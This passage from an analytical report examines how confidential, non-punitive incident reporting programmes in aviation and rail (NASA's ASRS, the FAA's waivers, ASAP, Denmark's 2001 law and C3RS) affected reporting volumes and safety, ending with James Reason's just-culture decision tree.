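NASA received 34,348 reports in 1998, 91,970 in 2016 and 107,879 in 2019. The annual count dropped to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic, and was back to 106,087 in 2023. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) gives an average of 11,000 a month for the first half of 2025. NASA received 8,846 reports in February 2026 and 11,992 in June. By April 2026, the system had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts in total.

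The number of alerts has not grown with the number of reports. NASA sent about 43 alerts a month in the first quarter of 1976 and 35 in June 2026, while monthly intake rose from about 490 reports to nearly 12,000. The rate fell from one alert for every 11 reports to one for every 343. The reason is unclear. Many of the extra reports may describe hazards that NASA already knows about, or personal slips that nobody else could fix. Airlines also now forward copies of reports from their own internal programmes. But the analysts may be unable to follow up as large a share of reports as they once did.

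NASA screens and categorises every report, but only a minority of events get the full analysis. According to Connell's *Aviation Safety Incident Reporting*, 34,348 reports in 1998 produced 8,402 incidents in the database, or about one for every four reports. The share of reports that fed into the database was probably somewhat higher, since several can describe the same incident. Intake has roughly tripled since then, so the share is now lower unless the analysts' output has tripled too.

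The mix of reporters has also changed. In a sample from the first quarter, controllers sent 34 per cent of the reports, but they sent less than 4 per cent in June 2026. Pilots sent 64 per cent that month, and flight attendants 17 per cent. Connell suggests that the waiver gave controllers less reason to report because they came under different disciplinary rules. NASA warns that its reports are not a representative sample of what happens in the air.

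### The record on confidentiality

In 2021 the FAA stated that nobody had breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management. Connell had made the same claim after 23 years and more than 470,000 reports. Both statements come from the agencies responsible for the system, but I find them credible. A pilot who faced enforcement because of a leaked report would have had good reason to complain, and the unions that had promoted the system would surely have taken up the case. NASA also holds very little that could leak, because it has a reporter's name only from the day the report arrives until it returns the strip, except for accident and crime reports, which it must pass on.

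### Britain's CHIRP

Britain's counterpart is the Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting Programme (CHIRP), which began in 1982. NASA lists it among the foreign systems that apply the ASRS model. A charitable trust runs it, so, as with ASRS, the organisation that receives reports is separate from the regulator. The trust has no power over a reporter's licence and cannot waive a penalty, which only the regulator could do.

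CHIRP also publishes lessons from its reports in bulletins called FEEDBACK. Britain's aviation regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), announced one in *CHIRP Drone/UAS FEEDBACK Edition 15* (2026). The bulletin covers four reports, including one about a drone that flew away and one about a drone that its operator inadvertently flew out of sight.

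## What happened when immunity was granted, narrowed or withdrawn

The decision model predicts that people will report more when the law protects them better and less when it protects them worse. American regulators changed that protection several times between 1956 and 1979, and Denmark changed it in 2001. These changes allow only a rough test of the prediction, because something else usually changed at the same time and some of the counts needed for comparison are missing.

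### Near collisions in the air, 1956 to 1971

Before 1956 some American airlines tried to collect anonymous reports of near collisions, but the schemes failed because pilots feared that the federal government would discipline them. In February 1956 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated civil flying, tried to remove that fear with a special regulation. According to the FAA's official chronology, quoted in *FAA History Lesson* (Brown, 2008), the board would keep reporters' names confidential and would not discipline pilots for what they reported, but it could still act if it learned of a violation by other means. The chronology calls this immunity, though the regulation only barred the board from using pilots' reports against them.

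A bar on using reports against pilots gave them no extra reason to report. The FAA had invited voluntary reports of near collisions since 1959, but it still heard that people did not report because they feared enforcement. According to the FAA's *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968), even those who did report often left out the useful information.

The FAA therefore went much further, promising from 1 January 1968 to take no action against anyone involved in a reported near collision, even if its own investigation later found a violation. One report covered both crews and the controller, and the policy made no exception for recklessness. The promise of secrecy was weaker. The FAA asked reporters for their names and signatures on a form sent straight to the agency, and it would withhold the details from the public only if the reporter asked in writing.

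The FAA planned the study for one year. Brown records that in December 1968 it added a second. The FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969) extended the waiver to the end of 1971. The agency had made changes in response to the 1968 reports and wanted to see whether the changes worked. The FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972) announced that the waiver had ended on 31 December 1971. It still invited reports and gave an assurance that any corrective action would be positive and not disciplinary.

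Eisenbraun gives a different chronology, in which the FAA revoked immunity after about a year, reports fell dramatically and the agency abandoned the scheme. The circulars show that immunity lasted four years, so any fall after its withdrawal would have come in 1972, not 1969. Eisenbraun gives no figures for the fall and relies on testimony given at a 1979 congressional hearing by witnesses who were defending immunity.

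The available counts leave out the most important years, those between the waiver period and 1980. *A Statistical Evaluation of Aircraft Collision-Hazard Warning System Techniques* (1970) put reported near collisions at more than 2,000 a year while the waiver was in force. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Number of Pilot-Reported Near Midair Collisions (NMAC) by Degree of Hazard* (2012) starts in 1980. The GAO, Congress's audit office, counted a total of 2,610 reports from 1986 to 1988.

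| Year | Could a pilot get a waiver? | Near collisions reported |
|---|---|---|
| About 1969 | Yes, by reporting to the FAA | Over 2,000 (estimate) |
| 1980 | Only by reporting to NASA | 568 |
| 1985 | Only by reporting to NASA | 758 |
| 1986–88 | Only by reporting to NASA | 870 a year on average |
| 1990 | Only by reporting to NASA | 454 |
| 2005 | Only by reporting to NASA | 138 |

Reports in 1980 were at little more than a quarter of their level under the waiver. The loss of immunity probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because by 1980 pilots could report to NASA instead, and flying had probably become safer. According to aiREFORM, the FAA's study of the 1968 reports found that most of the hazardous incidents happened in crowded airspace near large airports, where aircraft directed by controllers mixed with others flying by sight. The FAA had begun acting on those findings before the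 waiver expired.

The FAA also lost reports. In *Aviation Safety*, a study for Congress, Moore (1987) explains that until 1985 a report entered the FAA's database only after an inspector had investigated it. Inspectors never investigated some reports, and others never reached headquarters. When the agency recounted, its total rose from 286 to 475 for 1983 and from 299 to 589 for 1984. If it had similar losses in 1980, the true total for that year was nearer 1,000.

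The count in the table also fell sharply without any comparable change in immunity. It nearly halved between the late 1980s and 1990, then fell by more than two thirds between 1990 and 2005. The model predicts the drop after 1971, but these numbers cannot show how much of it the waiver caused.

### The tenfold rise under NASA

The FAA restored the waiver in May 1975, when it opened its general reporting programme. Brown notes that the Air Line Pilots Association was sceptical from the start and wanted a third party to handle the reports. NASA took over the following April, and reports rose roughly tenfold, according to Eisenbraun. NASA was soon receiving more than 5,000 a year, where the programme's designers had expected 2,000, so the FAA must have been receiving about 500.

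At first sight, this is a good test of whether it matters who receives the reports, because the immunity waiver hardly changed. It still covered everyone involved and still excluded recklessness, so it cannot explain a tenfold rise in reporting.

However, the FAA had first asked the main aviation organisations, including the pilots' and controllers' unions, for their support. They agreed to recommend the system to their members after the FAA dropped airline names and aircraft models from the planned database. Pilots in 1976 therefore had a new place to send reports, NASA, and a union telling them it was safe to do so. The figures cannot separate the effects of these two changes.

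The near-collision study is a further complication, because pilots were evidently willing to confess to the FAA under some conditions. Between 1968 and 1971 the FAA received the reports itself, and it seems to have attracted over 2,000 a year about near-collisions alone. In 1975 it received perhaps a quarter as many about all aviation hazards.

One difference is that the 1968 waiver had no exceptions, while the FAA could decide that an act fell outside the 1975 one. Reporters need little trust in an agency to rely on a promise without exceptions. When there are exceptions, they have to guess how the agency will apply them, so a neutral receiver that keeps their names secret becomes much more valuable. The other difference is that the earlier study had left distrust behind. The FAA came to see secrecy as very important to reporters, but secrecy was the weakest part of its 1968 promise.

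Most of the tenfold rise came with the change in who received the reports and the endorsements that went with it. This does not show that the waiver was unnecessary, because NASA has never run the system without one. Reynard thought that a successful system could conceivably start without a waiver, but that a bar on using reports for enforcement was essential. He also recalled that the aviation community had not specifically asked for the waiver in 1975 and 1976, and that the FAA had volunteered it.

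### The 1979 dispute

In March 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, announced a plan to withdraw the waiver. NASA's role and the bar on using reports for enforcement would stay, but if radar or a witness revealed a violation, the pilot would no longer be able to escape the penalty by showing that someone had reported it to NASA. Bond held that "freedom from self-incrimination is one thing and freedom from accountability is quite another". Eisenbraun covers the debate in the hearings and letters.

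Bond's main evidence was that immunity had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, about 26 per cent of the total. The FAA had completed the other 324. Enforcement actions against airlines and their staff had also fallen by 22 per cent while traffic grew. At least one airline was handing its pilots blank forms and telling them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation.

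The opponents challenged Bond's figure of 116 halted cases. The waiver applied even if the FAA missed the 45-day deadline for asking NASA about an incident. Congressman John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, found that about 28 per cent of the halted cases had stopped because of a missed deadline, a problem that a small administrative change could fix. In another 40 per cent, he found shortcomings in the FAA's own equipment or procedures. If those shares apply to Bond's 116 cases, about 37 cases in two years involved neither problem.

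The 28 per cent is a fair deduction. The 40 per cent is less convincing, because a pilot can break a rule while the FAA's equipment is also at fault, and the waiver would still have blocked that case. Faulty equipment is a good reason to want the pilot's report, but it does not show that the waiver left enforcement unharmed.

NASA's managers had different figures, from a sample of the FAA's queries in 1978. Of about 3,300 queries, only 175 (just over 5 per cent) matched a report. In 21 of those the waiver did not apply, for instance because the act was deliberate, and the FAA's staff had apparently dropped cases they were free to pursue.

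Both figures could be right, because they cover different groups. The 5 per cent match rate covers all the FAA's queries, which involved every sort of pilot and a great many events, most of which would presumably never have led to a penalty. Bond's figure of one blocked case in four covers only airline pilots whom the FAA was ready to punish. Those pilots had the most to lose, and they had unions and employers to remind them about the form, so it would not be surprising if they filed far more often than everyone else.

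The opponents also maintained that only about 3 per cent of the 5,500 reports a year concerned enforcement matters. This figure seems to rest on the same 175 matches. It would be correct if those were a full year's matches, but the sample covered only a third of the year's queries. If the 3,300 queries were that third, the year's matches would come to about 525, or nearly 10 per cent of reports. In either case, Bond could reply that a waiver relevant to so few reports was hardly the reason people filed the rest. The best answer is that reporters often do not know whether they have broken a rule, and someone who is unsure has to think about the penalty even if it turns out that there was no violation.

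The waiver had never covered accidents, so it could hardly have protected anyone who caused one. This weakens another of their points, that none of the abuses had involved an accident, an injury or a death.

Bond's claim that the reports were worthless anyway was weak. He said that the FAA's regional directors unanimously thought they had learned nothing significant from NASA that they did not already know. But one pilot reported that, as he approached Las Vegas on a moonless night, the controller cleared the aircraft to descend to 3,500 feet at the pilot's discretion and then gave it a heading. The pilot grew worried about the mountains and asked for the minimum safe altitude at least three times before learning that it was 4,800 feet. NASA had already received a similar report from another pilot. It told the FAA, which changed its procedures at Las Vegas. The incidents nearly repeated what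 had happened near Dulles in 1974, except that this time the second crew survived and NASA connected the two reports.

Much of the opposition to Bond's plan came from a misunderstanding. John O'Donnell, the president of the Air Line Pilots Association, said that nobody would give details of an incident and then let the FAA build a case on them. Under Bond's plan, the FAA would still have been barred from using reports that way. But Burton had warned Bond that the average pilot, who was usually suspicious of the FAA, might miss the distinction and stop reporting.

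Bond had also acted against the views of the system's advisory committee. After a hearing in April, he agreed to delay the change and negotiate. The new rule took effect on 1 July 1979.

| | Rule from 1976 | Bond's plan | Rule from July 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who escapes a penalty? | Everyone involved, if anyone reported | Nobody | Only a person who can prove they reported |
| What about someone with an earlier violation? | Still covered | Not covered | Not covered |
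| Time allowed for reporting | 5 days | Irrelevant to enforcement | 10 days |
| Does the FAA finish its investigation? | No | Yes | Yes, and it may record a violation |
| May the FAA use the report as evidence? | No | No | No, and a regulation now forbids it |

(The FAA later softened the second row, so that only a violation in the previous five years counts.)

The compromise gave Bond most of what he wanted on enforcement. An inspector's work could now end in a finding of violation even when the pilot had filed a report. Pilots could still avoid the penalty for a first mistake, and the bar on using reports moved from an agreement between two agencies into federal regulations, so a future head of the FAA could not quietly drop it.

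### Report volume after 1979

Reporting rose after the waiver was narrowed. NASA had received a little over 17,000 reports in the three years or so before the new rule took effect, or roughly 5,500 a year. By the reporting system's twentieth anniversary in April 1996, the total had passed 338,000 (NASA, 1996), which works out at about 19,000 a year under the narrower waiver. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) gives an annual figure of 32,000 by then.

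A long-run average could hide a dip in the first year or two. It also counts reports rather than events, and the new rule gave people a reason to file more reports about the same event. Before July 1979, a captain was protected from a penalty if the first officer had already filed. Afterwards, everyone who might face a penalty had to file their own report to be protected. Eisenbraun predicted in 1980 that this would keep the number of reports up while changing their character. If three crew members each report the same altitude error, the count triples but no additional event comes to light, although three accounts are more useful than one.

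The change in who reported is more worrying. Controllers sent 44.5 per cent of the roughly 14,000 reports received up to early 1979, or more than 2,000 a year. In March 1996 they sent 83 of 2,568, about 3 per cent. If that month was typical, controllers were sending about 1,000 reports a year, roughly half as many as before, while the annual total from all reporters had grown about sixfold.

This fits what John Leyden, the president of the controllers' union, had told Congress. He warned that controllers would be reluctant to report candidly if they might implicate a colleague or a pilot. A controller who reported a pilot's mistake had protected the pilot under the old rule, but the new rule removed that protection. Bond had argued that withdrawing immunity would do no harm because 6 in 10 reports of human error came from an observer or third party. But many of these people may have been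 reporting because they could do so without getting anyone into trouble.

The narrower waiver does not fully explain this, though. In 1981 the government dismissed about three quarters of the country's air traffic controllers after a strike. The union that called the strike had endorsed the reporting system in 1976, and the controllers who replaced its members had no part in that endorsement.

Reynard thought the compromise saved the system, because the FAA would otherwise have eventually ended the broad waiver and the reporting programme with it. He ran the programme, and nobody can test his claim, but Bond's speech makes it plausible. A regulator has to defend a waiver for as long as it lasts, and an embarrassing case can force the regulator to end the waiver.

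### Denmark's 2001 law

In 2001 Denmark's parliament set up a compulsory, confidential reporting system for aviation incidents. The law protected air traffic controllers and pilots from punishment over what they reported, with exceptions such as accidents and sabotage, and made it an offence to break the confidentiality of reports. The figures usually quoted for Danish air traffic control are about 15 reports in the year before the new system and more than 900 in the year after.

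Danish flying cannot have become sixty times more dangerous in a year, so nearly all of the rise must have come from people reporting what they would previously have kept to themselves, or from a broader understanding of what to report. If that understanding stayed the same and controllers reported every incident in the second year, they had been reporting less than 2 per cent of incidents before.

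Denmark introduced a duty to report, immunity and legally enforced secrecy together, so it is hard to tell which of them caused the rise in reports. The duty might have raised the number without immunity, though a duty to report mistakes that nobody else has seen is very difficult to enforce. The multiple is also high largely because controllers filed so few reports before the law. If they had been filing 150 a year, the same 900 reports would have been a sixfold rise.

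### Reports and collisions

The cases support the model's main prediction. People reported more when protection was broad or when a trusted body received the reports, and the Danish and NASA increases are too large to attribute to a change in flying conditions. The cases do not reliably show how large an effect a waiver has on its own. The 1979 change, which comes closest to isolating that effect, suggests that a system people already trust can keep working with a much narrower waiver, though it loses some reports from witnesses.

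These comparisons do not establish the effect on safety, because none includes a separate measure of danger. In the United States, pilots' reports of near collisions rose from 589 to 758 in 1985. There were 24 midair collisions that year, the second-lowest total in twenty years, and none involved an airliner. Moore reports that the FAA found no statistical correlation between reported near collisions and actual collisions. Collisions are rare enough that a real connection could easily go undetected, but the figures do not support a claim that more reports meant fewer crashes.

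The near misses were also hard to compare, because the FAA counted any encounter that a pilot considered a near collision, whatever the distance between the aircraft. In 1980 the agency classed 118 of the 568 reports as critical, which generally meant that the aircraft had passed within 100 feet of each other, and 122 as no hazard.

A fall in the number of reports can do harm when the people responsible for safety want to believe that it reflects fewer incidents. After the controllers' strike, the FAA repeatedly cited a decline in reported near collisions as a sign that flying was as safe as before. The Aviation Consumer Action Project, a campaign group, obtained the raw reports from three of the agency's nine regions and found a significant number that had never reached the database. The FAA later acknowledged that near collisions had been rising steadily since the strike.

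Automatic recording can now supply some of the missing information. In 2012 the number of recorded cases in which aircraft flew too close together doubled to 4,394, according to Bellamy (2013). The FAA attributed the rise to better recording, because it had started to log every such event automatically instead of relying on controllers and pilots to report them. If the true number of events had stayed level, people had been reporting about half of them. An automatic count in 1971 and 1972 would have shown whether pilots stopped having near collisions when the waiver ended or only stopped reporting them.

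## Reporting programmes run with employers and unions

The waiver for pilots who report to NASA's system covers only the FAA's own penalties. An airline that learns of a mistake from another source can still dismiss the pilot, who may well fear dismissal more than a short suspension by the FAA.

Removing names also limits how a report can be used. Suppose a first officer keeps entering the wrong altitude because the airline's simulator course teaches an outdated procedure. NASA can publish the officer's report and warn about altitude errors in general. But once it has removed the names of the pilot and the airline, nobody can interview the first officer again or trace the error to that course. A programme inside the airline can do both if pilots trust it with their names.

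### How the Aviation Safety Action Program works

The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) is meant to earn that trust by giving the union and the regulator a say in what happens to each report. American Airlines took part from about 1994 (NBC DFW), and the FAA first published guidance in January 1997 (FAA, *Best Practices for Event Review Committees*). By January 2009, 73 airlines had signed 172 agreements, 66 of them for pilots, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's audit *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009).

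The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) sets out the current rules. The airline, the FAA and the employees' union, if there is one, first sign an agreement that any of them can leave at any time, for any reason. Employees then send their reports to a programme manager, who usually works for the airline. The reports are confidential but do not go to a third party, although some operators bring in an outside body to run the programme.

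The manager passes the report, with or without the name, to an event review committee of an airline manager, a union representative and an FAA inspector. The committee investigates, sometimes by interviewing the people involved, and decides whether to accept the report and what should follow. It works by consensus, meaning every member must find the decision acceptable, even if some would have preferred another. Under the rules, airlines and unions should not overrule their own representatives. If the members cannot agree about a possible violation, the FAA inspector decides whether to accept the report, so neither the airline nor the union has a veto in these cases.

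Since 2018 federal law has presumed that a report is acceptable. The committee must still exclude it if the conduct was reckless or deliberate, if the employee was acting outside the job, or if the event appears to involve crime, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol or intentional falsification. A narrow exception covers a pilot who knowingly breaks a rule to deal with an emergency in flight. The committee may also exclude a repeated lapse that it has already tried to correct in the same person. Airlines once had to enforce strict deadlines, but lateness no longer counts against a "sole-source" report, one that provides the only evidence of an event.

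| Outcome | What the FAA may do | What the airline may do |
|---|---|---|
| Committee accepts a sole-source report | Impose no penalty | Impose no discipline |
| Committee accepts a report, but other evidence exists | Impose no penalty | Discipline the employee using the other evidence |
| Committee excludes a report as reckless or deliberate | Use the basic facts to start its own investigation | Discipline the employee using other evidence |
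| Committee excludes a report over crime, drugs, alcohol or falsification | Use the whole report as evidence | Use the whole report as evidence |

The FAA waives sanctions, but the airline agrees only not to use the report against the pilot. If the mistake also shows up in the airline's own flight data, the pilot can still be fired after the committee accepts the report. As in the decision model, the airline's protection alone gives that pilot no extra reason to report.

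An excluded report can also leave its author worse off than a report to NASA would. Regulation forbids the FAA to use information derived from NASA's reports, but an inspector can use the date, flight number and apparent violation in an excluded ASAP report to open a case. Employees have to submit the report before they know whether the committee will exclude it. Many also send their reports to NASA. In its reply to the 2009 audit, the FAA estimated that at least 60 per cent of the reports NASA received from airline staff were ASAP reports.

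The committee responds to an accepted report with corrective action, such as training, mentoring or counselling. In the example, it could interview the first officer, discover the fault in the simulator course, arrange retraining and recommend that the airline rewrite the course. The retraining should not appear in the pilot's personnel file, but a pilot who fails to complete it loses the protection. The airline may decline to rewrite the course, as long as the programme manager records the reason.

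A report can also implicate a colleague. If a first officer's report shows that the captain may have broken a rule, the committee can invite the captain to file a report too. A captain who ignores the invitation faces an FAA investigation. This arrangement is more lenient than the NASA waiver, which after 1979 covered only people who had already filed, but a first officer may still hesitate to implicate a captain.

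Air traffic controllers have a similar programme, the Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP). The FAA employs and regulates most American controllers, so it can promise to withhold both workplace discipline and regulatory penalties. But controllers who distrust the FAA have nobody else to turn to, which makes their union's part in the programme more important.

### The disputes over discipline

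Pilots at Delta, Comair, American and US Airways withdrew from ASAP in this period, in disputes over what could happen to pilots who filed reports. Delta's pilots left in December 2006. The airline had been giving pilots who filed reports extra check rides, in which an instructor examines their flying. According to Delta's managers, the union wanted the company to leave those pilots alone and thought it wrong even to interview them.

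American's programme ended in October 2008, during contract negotiations. The FAA had extended the agreement once to give the two sides time to settle, according to AeroSafety World (2008). The pilots' union accused the airline of disciplining captains for inadvertent mistakes and wanted stronger protection. The airline told NBC DFW that it had preferred to keep the existing terms but the union had refused. According to the inspector general, the two sides could not agree on how far to limit the airline's power to discipline a pilot when it had learned of the event independently.

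The unions had a reasonable case about independent evidence, since dismissal is a much heavier penalty than the fine or suspension that the FAA had agreed to forgo. Their objection to check rides and interviews is harder to accept, although many pilots understandably saw a check ride as a punishment because they could fail it. If an airline cannot question or retrain a pilot who reports a weakness, its programme loses its main advantage over NASA's.

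Pilots could still report to NASA while their airline's programme was closed, as American's spokesman pointed out, but this gave them no promise from their employer. It is unclear how many fewer reports pilots made because of the lapses. The airlines held the records, and confidentiality rules kept even the inspector general from seeing them. According to Connell, the total number of reports NASA received rose by 5,909 to 45,603 in 2007, the first full year without Delta's programme. That total covers all US aviation, so it could easily hide a large fall at one airline.

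Delta's pilots rejoined the airline's Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) in January 2009, at the FAA's urging. American and its pilots announced that their program would resume in March, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF Praises Reinstatement of American Airlines ASAP* (2009). US Airways had also restored its agreement by May.

### A death in El Paso

The inspector general's audit began with a complaint from an FAA inspector. On 16 January 2006, a contract mechanic in El Paso, Texas, was killed while looking for an oil leak as two pilots ran the engine. Within 24 hours the pilots asked for protection under ASAP, and the committee accepted their report. The committee's FAA member had once flown for the same airline. He first saw the report at the committee's meeting a week after the death, though the airline and union members had received it immediately. He later gave them a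 copy of the confidential complaint about the case.

The inspector who complained considered the pilots reckless, but the committee found no intentional disregard for safety. The NTSB later found that contributing factors included the airline's poor training of contract mechanics and the airport's failure to publicise a ban on running engines above idle near the terminal. FAA investigators recommended fining the airline $55,000, and the pilots received warning letters.

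The inspector general argued that ASAP should exclude accidents, because the programme exists to uncover events that the authorities would otherwise miss, and they always hear about accidents. The FAA fully agreed with seven of the audit's eight recommendations but resisted this one. It replied that employees who trusted the programme might be more candid in a report written within a day than in an interview with an investigator. The inspector general rejected this argument, saying that aviation professionals know they have a duty to be candid.

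The FAA has the better argument about candour, since ASAP would be unnecessary if people always did their duty under threat of punishment. But the inspector general was right that the programme gains less from an accident than from a near miss that would otherwise stay hidden, and protecting pilots after a death is likely to lose public support. The FAA's 2020 rules define reckless and intentional conduct, as the audit had recommended, but still do not list accidents among the exclusions.

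The audit also found that some people had come to see ASAP as an amnesty, though its figures for this are weak. It reports that 50 per cent of respondents in the FAA's 2005 review described this perception (five of ten people), then 16 per cent in 2006 (two of twelve) and 25 per cent in 2007 (one of four). Respondents were asked how others outside the committee saw ASAP.

A more serious criticism was that the FAA learned very little from the reports. Inspectors sent headquarters quarterly summaries that usually gave the number of reports but not their subject. For a quarter in which one airline had 310 reports, the summary listed only three safety improvements. The FAA replied that a new system for combining the airlines' data would be able to find national trends by the end of 2010. At the time of the audit, 13 major airlines were taking part in the system, and an executive board controlled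 access to it.

### The FAA's 2015 compliance policy

In 2015 the FAA extended ASAP's preference for correction over punishment to many violations that nobody had reported. Under its compliance programme, the agency chooses the response it thinks will best bring a person or company back into compliance and prevent a recurrence. For an honest mistake, that may be training or a change of procedure. From 1 October 2015, the FAA also stopped issuing warning notices and letters of correction for accepted ASAP reports. Previously, it had issued one or the other when the reported event was already known from other evidence.

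The policy makes pilots less afraid to be honest with the regulator, but it also makes a waiver less valuable. In the earlier example of an unseen event, a full waiver saved the pilot $200 on average, which outweighed the $30 of net effort. If the FAA would now require only retraining that costs the pilot $500, the same 2 per cent chance of discovery makes the waiver worth $10, and a purely self-interested pilot would not report. Reports of unseen events then depend more on whether pilots think reporting does any good and on what their employer might do to them.

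Such a policy is difficult to judge from enforcement records. The FAA has decided to impose fewer penalties, so their number should fall whether or not people follow the rules more closely.

### The railways' version

Conditions for non-punitive reporting were less favourable at American railways than at airlines. Since 1908 an injured rail worker has had to prove the railway negligent to win compensation, and the amount depends on how the blame is shared, so each side gains by blaming the other. Federal rules also require railways to withdraw a driver's certificate for certain violations, so a manager who forgave one could get the company fined.

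The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railway safety, began planning the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) in 2003. The model agreement took two years to negotiate. Four sites joined for five years each: part of Union Pacific in 2007, part of Canadian Pacific in 2008, New Jersey Transit in 2009 and part of Amtrak in 2011. The main evaluation is *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019).

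C3RS combines features of NASA's system and ASAP. An employee reports to an outside receiver, at first the Bureau of Transportation Statistics and later NASA. The receiver interviews the employee, removes the names and, unlike in aviation, sends the account to the employee's railway. A peer review team of managers, union members and FRA inspectors looks for causes and recommends changes, and senior managers decide which to make. The FRA waives the rule on certificates, and the railway agrees not to discipline people for the kinds of event the agreement covers. If managers would normally have to know about an event, the employee must tell them promptly as well as reporting it to C3RS.

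That last condition turned out to prevent derailments directly. A train that runs through a wrongly set switch damages it, and the damage may derail the next train. At one site, crews had sometimes tried to repair the switch themselves to avoid discipline, and had not always done it correctly. Once they were protected from discipline, they told a manager, who had the switch repaired. Innes's polluters likewise clean up sooner if they can safely report themselves.

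### What the railway evaluations found

Ranney and colleagues disguise the sites by number.

| Site | Change in derailments | Comparison | Stayed in C3RS? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 per cent fewer caused by human factors | Another site on the same railway, with no significant change | No |
| 2 | 30 per cent fewer caused by damaged switches | The years before C3RS and months when nobody reported a damaged switch | Yes |
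| 3 | 20 per cent fewer, not statistically significant | The years before C3RS | Yes |
| 4 | 32 per cent fewer | A comparison site, where they fell 40 per cent | No |

The best evidence comes from Site 1, where derailments fell from 4.85 to 2.87 per 100,000 cars moved, while the comparison site's rate rose from 2.15 to 2.35. However, Site 1 started with more than twice the comparison site's rate, so it had more room to improve, and it was running another safety programme for part of the time.

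Without a comparison site, the 32 per cent fall at Site 4 would have looked like a success. Sites 2 and 3 had no comparison site, so a general improvement in railway safety could explain some of their results. But derailments at Site 2 returned to roughly their old rate when crews stopped reporting damaged switches, which fits staff's account of the repairs. Injuries there were also 18 per cent lower in periods when the site was carrying out relevant changes, although the evaluators had to decide which months counted as active use, and staff helped them choose which changes might have affected injuries.

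Disciplinary hearings at Site 3 fell by 39 per cent, which the evaluation equates to 89 avoided hearings and a saving of about $890,000. A programme that protects people from discipline should reduce hearings, so the fall reflects how much the railway applied its promise of protection and does not show whether anyone worked more safely. The evaluators recognised the same problem with speeding, where they could not use the number of withdrawn certificates as a measure because a report could itself stop the railway from withdrawing one.

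Site 4 had the worst-run programme, though it received more than three times as many reports per eligible employee as any other site. Many reports contained too little detail to be useful, and some staff seem to have filed them mainly to escape discipline, which suggests that a high count can reflect fear as well as trust. The railway also disciplined one employee who had filed a report, over an event related to it, and that person lost six months of work. The share of surveyed workers willing to report fell from 82 to 62 per cent at Site 4, while it rose from about half to 83 per cent at Sites 1 and 2.

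In a later evaluation, *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System*, Multer, Safar and colleagues (2024) found other weaknesses, including vague agreements, slow processing and the difficulty of hiding a reporter's identity on a small railway. They classified only 15.5 per cent of the changes that railways had made in response to reports as engineering changes, and 43.5 per cent as administrative or organisational. They suggest that the FRA look to ASAP as a model for improvements.

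### Why the large freight railways stayed out

Both freight sites left C3RS after their trials, while both passenger sites stayed. According to Ranney and colleagues, the railway at Site 1 doubted that NASA's national database would keep its identity secret. At Site 4, the railway wanted to protect crew members only if everyone in the crew reported, which might have produced fuller accounts, but the national unions refused. An opinion article in Trains, *Class I railroads must join confidential close call reporting system*, instead attributes Union Pacific's and Canadian Pacific's departures to the limits on disciplining workers.

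C3RS had 23 participating railways in August 2022, according to the GAO. After a Norfolk Southern train derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023 and released toxic gases, the seven largest freight railways (Class I) promised to join, according to FreightWaves' *Class I railroads pledge to sign on to federal close call reporting*. By January 2024 the programme covered only about 32,000 workers, while the big freight railways employed more than 100,000, according to Fortune (2024).

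The companies considered their internal reporting lines sufficient and, according to CBS News, complained that the federal system was cumbersome. Unions answered that workers feared retaliation if they used the companies' lines. The evaluations offer some support for the companies' complaint, describing slow processing and review teams that had to discuss every case in person. But workers said they lacked a way to report to someone with no power to discipline them, and a company's own line cannot provide that.

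PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reported that none of the Class I railways had fully joined by September 2025, though BNSF and Norfolk Southern had begun trials. A federal working group set up to negotiate the railways' participation had disbanded. In February 2026, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require all Class I railways and Amtrak to take part for two years, according to *AAR Gives Railway Safety Act the Cold Shoulder*.

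The newest evidence is the Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026), published in July. The unnamed railway tried C3RS with drivers and conductors at three terminals, initially for 12 months and later for about 18. Review team members said that staff doubted the promises of confidentiality and protection. The team members suspected that this was partly because the trial was short and the railway had dropped earlier safety schemes after a year. This is a discouraging sign for a two-year mandate, since the original trials lasted five years each.

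Each terminal had its own review team, whose local knowledge helped it understand even reports with little detail. One team found that outdated terminology was creating a hazard and corrected the terminology at its terminal. When the evaluators asked, the team agreed that other terminals probably had the same problem, but it had not recommended the change to those terminals.

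## How just culture separates error from recklessness

The FAA's waivers exclude deliberate or reckless acts, so someone has to decide which acts qualify. Even a small risk of a wrong decision can keep an honest person from reporting. Supporters of just culture want to make the decision predictable.

### Punishing everyone or no one

The British psychologist James Reason gave just culture its standard form in *Engineering a Safety Culture* (1997). In his version, organisations might even reward people for reporting hazards.

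Reason's example of punishing every error is a 1978 ruling by the English judge Lord Denning, who held that some jobs require such a high degree of skill, and lapses in them can have such serious consequences, that a single lapse can justify dismissal. Reason replied that every pilot and control room operator will fall short of that standard at some point, so employers would have to sack them all. Denning also ignored the working conditions that lead people into error.

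Reason found it equally unacceptable to excuse every unsafe act. A small proportion involve sabotage, drug use or reckless rule-breaking, and a blanket amnesty would offend people's sense of justice. Front-line staff, who are the most likely to get hurt, usually know which colleagues habitually bend the rules, and they lose faith in a disciplinary system that lets those colleagues carry on. Reason offers no data for this effect on morale, but it is plausible, so a waiver without exceptions could weaken the trust that a reporting system needs.

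### Reason's decision tree

Reason set out a series of questions for investigators to ask separately about each unsafe act after an accident or a serious near miss.

1. Did the person intend both the action and its consequences? If so, the act was sabotage or something like it, and probably a matter for the courts.
2. Had the person taken an unauthorised substance? Drinking or recreational drug use is highly culpable. Taking unauthorised medicine for an illness is less so.
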